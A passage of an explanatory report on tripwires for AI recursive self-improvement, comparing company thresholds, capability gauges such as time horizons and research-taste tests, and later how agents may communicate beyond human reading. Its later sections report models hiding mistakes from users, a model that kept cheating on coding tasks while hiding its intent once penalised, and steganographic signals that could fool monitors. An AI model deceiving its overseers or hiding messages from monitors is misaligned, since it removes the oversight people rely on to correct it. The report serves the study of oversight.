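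2. AI runs experiments. People choose the question, and the AI sets up the test, fixes what breaks and reports the result.
3. AI chooses experiments. It decides which ideas deserve the company's limited computing power, while people set broad goals.
4. AI trains a successor. It selects the data and methods, manages the training and produces a model better than itself.
5. AI repeats the cycle without people. Each successor starts work on the next one, and nobody has to approve the step.

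Companies have already reached some of these steps. According to the employee whom Scribner cites, OpenAI has largely automated the training of new experimental models, which puts it at least on the second step. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that AI collaborated on 90% of its research and development work and led about 26% of it. If "led" means deciding what to do next, that covers part of the third step. Critics replied that all this mostly reflects automated coding.

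The companies expect to go further. Lermen reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has predicted a fully automated research system made up of many agents by 2028, and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of that year. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September 2026, names building an automated AI researcher as a goal, along with "finding ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop".

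Where a line belongs depends partly on how speed builds up. Suppose that research is a series of tasks that have to happen one after another, and AI does some of them instantly. If AI takes over half the work, research goes twice as fast. If it takes over 90%, research goes ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. Most of the acceleration arrives as people give up the last few tasks. A company could automate steadily for years, see only modest effects, and then speed up enormously within a short time. (If people work in parallel with the AI and don't hold it up, the change would be smoother.)

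The first two steps are therefore poor places for a tripwire that stops work. Many harmless companies use AI to write code and run tests, and people still decide where the research goes. The top step is too late, because the cycle already runs without people and a tripwire depends on their approval.

When AI starts choosing experiments, people begin to lose their understanding of why the research is heading in a particular direction. This change is gradual, and it is hard to say exactly when an AI has "chosen" something that a person then accepts, so closer scrutiny suits this stage better than a halt. Training a successor is much easier to identify, because a large training run occupies many chips for a long time, leaves records and normally needs somebody's permission. An auditor could ask who selected the data and the method, and whether anyone at the company could have explained the choice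 before the run began. This is probably the best place for a mandatory stop.

### The wordings on offer

Most existing thresholds test whether AI can do the researchers' work, whether progress has sped up, or both.

Karnofsky included both tests in his tripwire because AI might speed up human researchers' work with abilities they lack, even if it never matches all their skills. His second test covers acceleration "by any mechanism", so it would also apply to Drexler's collection of services.

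Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a similar structure. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have comparable policies. The OpenAI wording in the table comes from the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, and the Google DeepMind wording from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. The OpenAI wording is provisional at best. The company began rewriting its framework in August 2026, after its Astra model neared the critical threshold for cyberattacks (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

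| Source | What AI can do | How fast progress is |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | All the tasks of the main capability research teams at a top AI company, or the equivalent, at similar total cost | Dramatically faster than in 2022–2024 |
| Anthropic | Replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost | Twice as fast as without significant help from AI, plausibly because of automation |
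| OpenAI, "High" | As useful as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | No separate test |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | Work as a superhuman research scientist | One generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Google DeepMind | Replace any Google team that works on improving AI, at comparable cost | Substantially faster than in the past, because of AI |

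The companies draw their lines in very different places. Anthropic's test of pace requires a doubling, while OpenAI's critical one requires a sustained fivefold speed-up, so two companies making identical progress could report opposite results and both be correct. OpenAI's "High" level comes much earlier than any of the others, around the second step of the ladder. Google DeepMind's wording refers to replacing one team, which is easier than replacing everyone at Anthropic, although Anthropic allows for a more expensive AI.

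Anthropic defines "twice as fast" as making as much progress in one year as two years would normally bring. In its example, normal progress multiplies a model's effective compute by 9 in a year, so doubled progress would multiply it by 81. A company could use AI to double its researchers' output and still be below this threshold, because twice the research effort doesn't necessarily bring twice the progress.

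Progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. The expected rate will become harder to estimate as AI becomes part of everything the company does, because no one will be able to observe research without it. Karnofsky avoids this difficulty by using a fixed period, 2022 to 2024, but a company could also meet his test simply by buying more chips and hiring more people. Anthropic tries to exclude those causes by asking whether automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and whether continuing the trend would probably bring even more acceleration.

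The most important words in Anthropic's version may be "observe or expect". A test that relies on measured acceleration will always be late, because the research behind the measured models is already over. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic published a document saying that it did not think its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it stated in a financial filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is going. Drexler anticipates this situation in his argument, and a test of individual models would not have caught it.

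Relying on expectations makes the finding harder to check. An outsider can re-examine measurements, but Anthropic hasn't published enough of its forecasts for anyone else to judge them. It didn't say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected. A company that wanted to delay the finding could forecast slow progress and disclose just as little.

Participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, took another approach in Beijing in March 2024. Their proposed red line was that no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This also covers an AI building new systems of similar or greater ability. The test is whether people approved the step and took part in it, regardless of how capable the AI is or how fast the field is moving.

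An inspector can check this rule by asking for a record of who approved a training run, which is simpler than estimating how fast research would have gone without AI. The rule also applies on the first occasion, before any acceleration appears in the data. But it is too broad, because read literally it might forbid an AI agent from improving its own notes or tools, which agents do routinely. It is also too narrow, because a company could comply by having a manager click "approve" on every new model, even if AI had chosen all the research and written the summary that the manager read.

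One way to repair this, based on Lermen's argument, is to count approval only if the person giving it can explain what has changed and why the new model is safe, using evidence that doesn't come solely from the AI system under review. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic similarly warns that AI systems may be doing much of the analysis behind the safety case by the time AI research is automated, so reviewers should consider whether those systems have manipulated key evidence. Anthropic also suggests that adding thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with less demanding requirements, may be sensible. A natural choice for such a threshold would be the point at which an AI chooses most of a company's experiments.

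## Measuring how close AI is to improving itself

Nobody can measure recursive self-improvement directly, so researchers measure parts of it. Some measures cover the work that goes into AI research, such as writing code or choosing experiments. Others track whether the models produced by that research are improving faster than before. By late 2026, AI was ahead of human experts on one of these measures and no better than chance on another, so anyone setting a tripwire has to know what each measure leaves out.

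### The share of code that AI writes

The simplest measure is the share of a company's new code that AI writes. According to Stokel-Walker, Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's systems, up from low single digits before early 2025. Anthropic also said that its engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as a few years earlier.

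The share of code written by AI is a misleading measure of how close AI is to improving itself. If output is eight times as large as before and people write a fifth of it, they are writing 1.6 times as much code as they used to. AI may have replaced little of their old work and added a lot of new code, some of which nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Counting lines also gives a throwaway test script the same weight as a better training method. And AI's share could reach 100% while people still make every decision about what to build.

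Anthropic's other figure, that Claude leads 26% of its model research and development, is more informative. According to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), Anthropic means that Claude can complete most of a task "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" under human supervision. Because people still write the prompt, this is mostly the second step on the ladder of automation, where people choose the question, not the third. Anthropic also decides for itself which work counts as led by Claude.

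### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is probably the best-known gauge. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software. A model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve showing how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A horizon of 27 hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours, not that the model itself works for that long.

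*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this was the highest reading for a public model in November 2026, on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles about every 3.6 months.

Even people who follow this trend closely have underestimated it. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, published a forecast for the end of 2026 that was out of date within weeks. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports that METR's dataset had only 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, and that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least some of the time by February. Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks by December, and the November reading supports her revised view.

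Her example also shows why capabilities are getting harder to measure. Once a model can solve most of the longest tasks in a set, those tasks can't show how much more it can do. The January version of METR's test, described in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at a little over five hours, with a plausible range from about three hours to twelve.

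Longer tasks are expensive to make. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than $1 million. At the November pace, the best public model would reach a 32-hour horizon less than a month after METR's update.

The growth rate is more trustworthy than the horizon itself. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), the doubling time changed by less than 10% however the analysis treated uncertainty about human times. But if METR's human times are wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon could be 2.3 times too high or too low. METR may also have used stronger people for the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time too, and its published data aren't enough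 to tell whether it did.

Multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given amount doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take humans two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the range of two to 30 minutes, the relationship between human time and difficulty was close to regular, so this irregularity can't explain the recent growth in time horizons.

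A bigger problem is that most of the tasks have answers a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes some tasks in METR's November tests that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

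Results from real work are also much less impressive. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They passed 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a finished model. If success falls with task length as it does in METR's tests, the agents' 50% horizon, the length of task they complete half the time, is a few hours on OpenAI's real work.

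The gap widens when the standard is raised to 80% success. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the length of tasks that AI completes at this rate inside OpenAI and Google with the length predicted from the same models' benchmark scores. The predictions were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Naam made the predictions by converting a general capability index into time horizons, which adds some error, and critics objected that some of the real tasks may have been impossible. Neither problem seems likely to explain a 33-fold difference. A more plausible explanation is that real tasks involve unclear goals, old code and no automatic grading, while benchmarks avoid these difficulties.

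### Choosing experiments

A company whose AI writes all the code still needs someone to decide which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models make these decisions, using eight open-ended tasks typical of advanced AI research.

The model under test acts as the researcher. It designs an experiment, and a separate coding agent carries it out and reports the result. The model then draws its conclusions and designs the next experiment, until it has used 40 hours on an H100 (a widely used AI chip) or 120 hours have passed. Every model is paired with the same coding agent, so a model can't do better simply by writing better code.

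Scores are based on how much computing power a model needs to reach the same result as an expert. If an expert needs 20 chip-hours of experiments and a model needs 10, the model has twice the expert's experimental taste. Sherburn recruited 24 experts and used the best attempt on each task as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 times that standard, at about a thirtieth of the average cost of an expert's run.

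This affects whether a shortage of chips would stall an intelligence explosion, because getting the same result from less than half the experiments has the same effect as more than doubling the supply of chips for research. But with only eight tasks, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37, so Opus 5.5 may be only slightly better than the experts.

The trend depends heavily on the scoring method. Measured by efficiency, the best models' advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Measured by the quality of the final result, performance doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Models have become much quicker at reaching good results without a matching jump in the quality of their best results. The same runs could therefore trigger a tripwire based on efficiency but not one based on final quality.

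TasteVal also gives the model its research problem, so it doesn't test the model's ability to pick interesting problems to solve, which is part of Sherburn's definition of research taste.

### Pretraining loss

The gauges so far look at what AI can do for researchers. Pretraining loss looks at the models that research produces. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. To calculate the loss, testers give the model text it hasn't seen and record the probability, p, that it assigned to each token that actually came next:

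loss = average of −ln(p) over all the tokens

A lower loss means better prediction. Perplexity is another way of writing the same quantity, and log-perplexity is the loss itself.

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss record, measured on its own code, and argued that AI developers should adopt the metric as a basis for shared safety standards (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and OpenAI is now below 0.8. A loss of 0.99 is like giving the right token a 37% chance each time, and a loss of 0.76 is like giving it a 47% chance.

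Small differences can matter a lot. Pachocki reported that a model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking mathematics, and expected more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old pace and less than five months at the new one.

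That is a striking change, but loss misses some major improvements. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, though they came out almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason before answering. A tripwire based on loss alone would not have gone off while AI went from chatbots to agents that could do hours of work.

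Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to estimate how much progress the gauge misses. Among downloadable reasoning models with the same loss, performance still improved about half as fast as it did for the best downloadable models overall, with a range of 35% to 75%. It isn't clear whether this holds for the leading companies' private models. If it does, a complete halt in pretraining progress would only about halve the speed of AI progress.

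Comparing companies is also hard, because the loss depends on the test text and on how a model divides text into tokens. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and its test set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz thought this possible but unlikely. Kaplan (2026) has since published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. That curve also falls over time, but one company's numbers alone can't be used to check a steep drop at the other.

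A tripwire on self-improvement also needs to separate AI's contribution from other causes of falling loss. The loss curve looks the same whether a company bought more chips, its staff had good ideas or AI had them.

### Judging which research is worth doing

Anthropic tested the two halves of alignment research separately and got very different results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents try to reduce ten known failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. But people had already identified each failure and found a way to measure it, so the agents had a score to improve.

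The same month, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell good safety research from bad when there was no such score. Claude wrote research proposals, and safety researchers scored them alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers' judgement was confident and the gap between the two proposals was clear. For each pair, a model has to pick the proposal that the researchers preferred.

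Guessing would get 50% of the 92 pairs right. The best model, Claude Fable 5, got 60% (about 55 pairs), while Baig and colleagues estimated that another human researcher would get 77% (about 71). Most models, including some of the best at long practical tasks, scored within the range that luck could produce. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* reports Sarah Wang's November rerun of the test, in which two newer models scored near chance and Astra scored below it.

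These results support only tentative conclusions. Each model's score has a margin of about ten percentage points either way, so nobody can rank the models with confidence or say that the newer ones got worse. Human researchers are also an unreliable standard, because they agreed with each other only 53% of the time before discussion and filtering. Fable 5 reached 69% on pairs of proposals that answered different questions, apparently because models give too much weight to how closely a proposal answers its question when both proposals answer the same one.

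Still, no model has improved on *TASTE* the way models have on almost every other measure. One obvious response is to train models on similar tests. But in a LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, one of its creators doubted that improvement on one hard-to-check research test would carry over easily to others, and thought that models would already be much stronger if it did.

### Why the gauges disagree

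Part of the disagreement is only apparent, because a large speed-up in one part of research speeds up research as a whole much less. The most direct evidence about research as a whole comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times) and attributed most of the acceleration to AI, as Mowshowitz reports. The main published measure is an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models' results on many benchmarks onto one scale.

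Anthropic's staff, meanwhile, informally estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explained how both figures could be right:

1. A model's overall capability depends on the chips used to train it and on the quality of the software. If the supply of chips grows at its usual rate, software has to improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
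2. Better software takes both researchers' work and experiments. If the two matter equally and the number of experiments doesn't jump, the researchers' work has to speed up by the square of that figure, or about four to nine times.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more. Cotra's rough estimate is ten times.

A tenfold gain in researchers' productivity, an eightfold rise in code output and a doubling of the pace of progress can all occur at the same company. A tripwire set at the tenfold productivity gain may therefore be nearly the same as one set at the doubling of progress.

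The second step assumes that researchers can partly make up for a shortage of experiments. If they couldn't, no amount of AI labour would have doubled Anthropic's pace. METR's finding is therefore some evidence that chips don't set a hard limit, but only if AI caused the doubling. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking it did. It redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and METR says much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in more than one way.

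The figures also changed quickly. Before Claude Opus 5.5 was released in September, METR (2026) tested it on five tasks over ten business days to judge whether it would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research. The document published with the model gave a speed-up of 1.5 times or more. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the whole year.

The rest of the disagreement is real, and it depends on the kind of work being measured. AI does best where a computer can check the answer, because companies can then train a model by rewarding it for correct results. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up where answers are harder to check. Time horizons and TasteVal mostly measure work that a computer can check, while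 TASTE measures work that is harder to check, as did METR's request for new evaluations.

Zitong Yang, a computer scientist whose Stanford doctoral dissertation was on self-improving AI, thinks the difficulty of checking results holds automation back. In an interview for *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?* (Schlak, 2026), he said that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve, and that AI isn't good enough at evaluating its own results. Schlak reports that Anthropic's developers check AI-written code line by line because too much of it doesn't work. Yang argued that the self-improvement loop may stop after the first round if a system can't tell whether its last change helped.

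Faster checking tools could weaken this objection for code, where tests can catch many mistakes. They would help less with choosing a research direction for the next six months, because nobody finds out whether the choice was right until the six months are over. Making such choices is also what separates AI that replaces researchers from AI that helps them, and it is the ability that existing measurements capture worst.

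### How early the alarm should go off

Even a perfect test measures a model's ability only on the day it is run. Suppose a developer decides that the danger begins when a model can do research tasks that take a person a working month, or about 167 hours. If the tripwire is also set at 167 hours, a model could score 160 hours on one test and be far past the threshold by the next.

If the horizon doubles every d months and tests are t months apart, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) between tests. With METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, that factor is about 1.8 for three months and 3.2 for six. A developer who tests twice a year therefore has to set the alarm at less than a third of the actual threshold. The last column of the table also allows for a possible 2.3-fold error in the horizons.

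| Time between tests | Growth between tests | Alarm for a 167-hour line | Alarm allowing for error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 138 hours | 60 hours |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 94 hours | 41 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 53 hours | 23 hours |
| 12 months | 10 times | 17 hours | 7 hours |

Getting from 27 hours to 167 takes about 2.6 doublings. If the trend holds, public models will get there in about nine and a half months, in September 2027. But a cautious developer testing twice a year would set its alarm at 23 hours, which public models have already passed. With quarterly tests, it would set the alarm at 41 hours, which public models would reach in about two months on the same trend.

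The developer also needs time to respond. If better security takes three months to install, a developer that tests twice a year needs nine months of warning, so the alarm has to be set at about 30 hours instead of 53, before any allowance for error. A faster trend would lower it further. METR's January estimate of the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days, and at that rate the horizon more than quadruples in six months.

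Frequent testing therefore looks well worth the effort. A developer who moves from twice-yearly to monthly tests can set the alarm threshold more than two and a half times as high with the same protection, and so avoid many false alarms. But testing takes people and time, and good new tasks are getting more expensive. A reasonable compromise would be to run cheap automatic tests every month and a thorough one whenever they show a jump. The tests should cover a company's internal models, which are usually ahead of those available to the public.

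The 167-hour threshold is a guess. Horizons are much shorter on real work, so a model that passes a month-long benchmark task might still be unable to do a month of actual research. Someone who trusts Naam's comparison could reasonably set the threshold much higher, while someone who worries that automating only the checkable parts of research would be enough for AI to improve itself might set it lower.

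### Who thinks the line is close

Whether AI has reached the threshold for improving itself depends on which threshold people mean. Cotra concluded on 6 November 2026 that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Earlier that week, Anthropic had told investors only that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. The threshold concerns pace, however, and people at Anthropic still direct the research.

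Anthropic was more cautious in June about AI that develops its own successor. *When AI builds itself* stated, "We are not there yet, and recursive self-improvement is not inevitable," but added that it could arrive sooner than most institutions are prepared for. OpenAI took a similar position in September in *Research acceleration* (2026), which announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

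Jack Clark, the computer scientist Jeff Clune and the writer Benjamin Todd have each given dates for what comes next. Clark made his forecast to Axios, in *Behind the Curtain*, and Clune gave his to Schlak in July 2026. Mowshowitz quotes Todd's extrapolation.

| Who | What would happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| Todd | Claude leads Anthropic's research, then comes close to automating it fully | Mid-2027, then the end of 2027 |
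| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher works under human supervision | March 2028, as a target |
| Clark | A model can make a better version of itself with no help | More than 60% likely by the end of 2028 |
| Clune | Self-improving AI exists | 10% likely by mid-2028, 50% by mid-2031 |

These forecasts differ by more than their dates because they describe different events. OpenAI could meet its target with people still making every important decision, whereas Clark imagines telling a system to "make a better version of yourself" and leaving it to do so. Todd extrapolates his dates from Anthropic's own record of how much work Claude leads. This assumes that AI will take over the last and hardest decisions as smoothly as it took over the earlier ones.

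Some of those making claims about self-improving AI have a financial interest in them. Anthropic made its June statement days after confidentially filing to sell shares to the public, and Clune's company, Recursive Superintelligence, has raised more than $650 million to build self-improving AI. Critics suspected Anthropic of using the danger to advertise its technology. But a claim can be true even if it benefits the company making it, and METR, which has no shares to sell, found much the same acceleration.

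John Thickstun of Cornell University, who doubts that a breakthrough is near, told Fortune that a kind of recursive self-improvement has been going on for years, since researchers already use one generation of models to write code for the next. He thinks experiments in having AI train better AI have produced minor improvements but no big creative leaps. This is a useful warning against treating every use of AI in research as the start of an intelligence explosion, but past experiments provide little evidence about what a system with a 27-hour horizon could do.

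In 2025 Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI training company Mechanize, told Transformer, in *When AI starts writing itself*, that AI was "very far" from doing even fairly simple software engineering on its own. That doubt now looks weaker, because public models complete half of the 27-hour software tasks that METR sets them. Yang's doubts about choosing goals and judging results have held up better so far, because models have improved much less in those areas.

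## Agents that communicate in ways people cannot read

People who automate AI research, or any other work, will supervise most of it by reading what the agents write. An engineer who wants to know why an agent deleted a folder reads the agent's reasoning and the messages other agents sent it. Agents' actions are less informative, because the same action can serve different purposes. An agent that downloads a dataset may need it for the job or may be looking for the answers to a test, and often only the text shows which.

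Unreadable messages could justify a tripwire even if the agents are doing nothing wrong, as in the TED example behind Schmidt's call to unplug such agents.

Reading a model's written reasoning has never been a complete check, because models leave things out, as the probes of Mythos Preview showed. But reading it still catches a lot. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had left instructions for their future selves to hide mistakes from users (Scribner, 2026, *What to know about neuralese, the secret language only AI understands*). People could find those instructions because the models had written them in words.

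### Four meanings of "their own language"

People use the phrase for at least four different things.

Speakers who work together for a while develop shorthand and slang. Agents drop articles, abbreviate names and give old words new meanings. A newcomer can't follow this at first, but a glossary and some context are usually enough to understand it.

A machine code looks or sounds like noise but follows a published rule. Morse code and compressed file formats are familiar examples. Anyone with the right decoder can recover the original exactly.

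Steganography means hiding a message inside ordinary text. One agent might send another a bland status report and choose between "finished" and "completed" to signal whether the recipient should go ahead with something else. A person reading the report would understand every word without noticing the signal.

Neuralese uses vectors, the long lists of numbers that represent text inside a model, instead of words. A model normally turns its latest vector into a token before it continues, but it can instead feed the vector back into itself or pass it to another model. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information. A vector of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, can hold about 65,000 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much, although a model probably uses only a small part of that capacity.

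Schulz (2025) draws similar distinctions for the reasoning of a single model, separating neuralese from reasoning that is still in text but has become hard to monitor because of drift in the wording, steganography or "alien" ways of thinking.

| Meaning | What a reader needs | Threat to oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Shorthand and slang | Context and a glossary | Low at first, but it grows if the drift continues |
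| Decodable machine code | The public decoder | Very low, as long as someone keeps the logs |
| Hidden meaning in ordinary text | The key, or a reason to suspect there is one | High, because readers think they have understood |
| Neuralese | A translation tool whose accuracy someone has tested | High, because there are no words to read |

Hidden meaning is the most worrying of these in principle, because the check fails without anyone noticing. It is also difficult, since both agents need the same key and a reason to use it. Training can accidentally give them that reason. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on coding tasks. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but no longer wrote down its intention to do so. A developer who enforces a language tripwire by training models not to sound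 suspicious could get the same result.

Neuralese is easier to notice because somebody normally has to build it. An agent that works by typing commands and reading the output can't send its vectors to another agent that way. Engineers have to connect the two models or give a model an internal loop. Agents that meet on a website may well invent slang, but they won't start using neuralese unless they gain control of the software that runs them.

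### Facebook's bots, invented codes and GibberLink

The best-known story of AI inventing its own language was mostly a product of bad headlines. In June 2017 Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook published an experiment in which two chatbots negotiated how to divide books, hats and balls. Each bot earned points for the items it got, based on values the other bot couldn't see. The bots first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, then practised against each other. The scoring rewarded good deals but not grammar, and when both bots kept learning during practice, their messages drifted from English into lines like "balls have zero to me to me to me".

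The researchers wanted bots that could bargain with people, so they trained only one bot in the pair and left the other unchanged, still using English. Weeks later, news outlets reported that Facebook had shut down an AI in alarm because it had created a secret language. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, replied that changing the settings of an experiment is not the same as unplugging an AI. The repeated words may have been a code for quantities, or just meaningless output from a system whose training no longer rewarded good English.

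In another 2017 experiment, Satwik Kottur and colleagues deliberately had agents invent a code. One agent saw one of 64 objects, which differed in shape, colour and style, and a second agent had to work out two of those properties by exchanging symbols with it. When the agents had plenty of symbols, the first gave each object its own symbol. The pair scored almost perfectly, but a person studying the symbols would have found none that stood for "red" or "square". Codes with recognisable parts appeared only after the researchers restricted the agents' symbols and memory. Agents can therefore end up with an unreadable code without any motive for secrecy, because it may be the easiest solution when nothing rewards a readable one.

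Some of these codes can be translated into English. Jacob Andreas, Anca Dragan and Dan Klein of the University of California, Berkeley, showed how in *Translating Neuralese* (2017). They treated an agent's message and an English phrase as equivalent if both would lead a listener to the same beliefs about the world. This worked in simple games, where a listener might need to know only which of two pictures the speaker had seen. Messages about a research programme could lead to far more beliefs, and nobody has listed them.

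In GibberLink, a demonstration that spread widely in February 2025, two AI voice agents switch from speech to a machine code of chirping tones. Two programmers, Boris Starkov and Anton Pidkuiko, built it at a hackathon. In the video, one agent phones the other about booking a hotel for a wedding, and they switch once they establish that both are AI. Starkov and Pidkuiko had told them to do this, and the tones came from GGWave, a free public program for sending data by sound. English text appeared on screen as the agents chirped. GGWave sends roughly 8 to 16 characters a second, about the speed of ordinary speech, so the saving came mainly from not having to generate and recognise a voice.

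GibberLink would have triggered a tripwire worded as "agents stop using human language", even though anyone with GGWave could have decoded the call. That tripwire would miss a signal hidden in an English email.

### Drift in reasoning and in simulated societies

Models that reason in writing have drifted from ordinary language, much as Facebook's bots did. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model by rewarding correct answers, the model's reasoning began to mix languages and became hard to read. For the next version, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which made performance slightly worse. Later in 2025, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI found that OpenAI's o3 model used words such as "disclaim", "overshadow" and "vantage" with meanings that were hard to determine.

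Models' written reasoning can drift only so far from readable language as long as they need text to think. Andresen's *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret* compares this reasoning to scratch paper. A model can do only so much work in a single pass, but it can write down one step and use it for the next. The notes only have to make sense to the model, but a model that learned from human writing starts with human words.

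Models still depend heavily on those notes. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, found that the length of tasks models can do without written reasoning has doubled roughly every year. METR's ordinary time horizon, at its recent pace, grows about tenfold in a year. The two measures use different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but most of the recent growth seems to have come from work that models do with written reasoning. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of a METR report, counts agents' reliance on written reasoning for the most complex tasks as a key safeguard.

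Agents' language also drifts when they talk to each other. The New York company Emergence puts agents built on models from several leading companies into simulated societies to interact. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Agents Are Talking in Secret Codes Humans Can't Understand* (2026), the agents developed phrases and shared meanings within days, without being asked to. DeepSeek's agents called a bot that makes tools for others a "forge-smith". Anthropic's agents used "name-first" as praise for an agent that puts its name to a statement. Agents from the French company Mistral warned each other that "the ledger remembers", meaning that past behaviour counts, and the phrase appeared more than 5,000 times.

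One Anthropic agent described "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". A "cold hand" seems to have been an independent reviewer, so the agent probably meant that the paper improved with each of three reviews. A DeepSeek agent's remark about a "valve that can't be ghosted" is harder to understand, even for a reader who knows that "demurrage", a word from the same sentence, meant a tax on idle wealth.

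Most of this is slang that a reader can follow after learning a few terms, and a phrase that agents repeat thousands of times is poorly suited to hiding information. Emergence's finding that agents adopt each other's vocabulary without instructions is still useful, because it means a glossary will go out of date. But a collection of striking phrases can't show how much of the agents' conversation a reader would have missed.

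### Whether agents already use neuralese

On 8 December, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made the much stronger claim in *AI safety can't wait* (2026) that agents are "beginning to communicate with one another in language that humans don't understand". He called this language neuralese. Landymore (2026), in *President of Microsoft Warns That AI Agents Are Colluding With Each Other*, also quotes him as fearing a future in which AI systems update themselves, look for computing power and talk across large networks in such a language.

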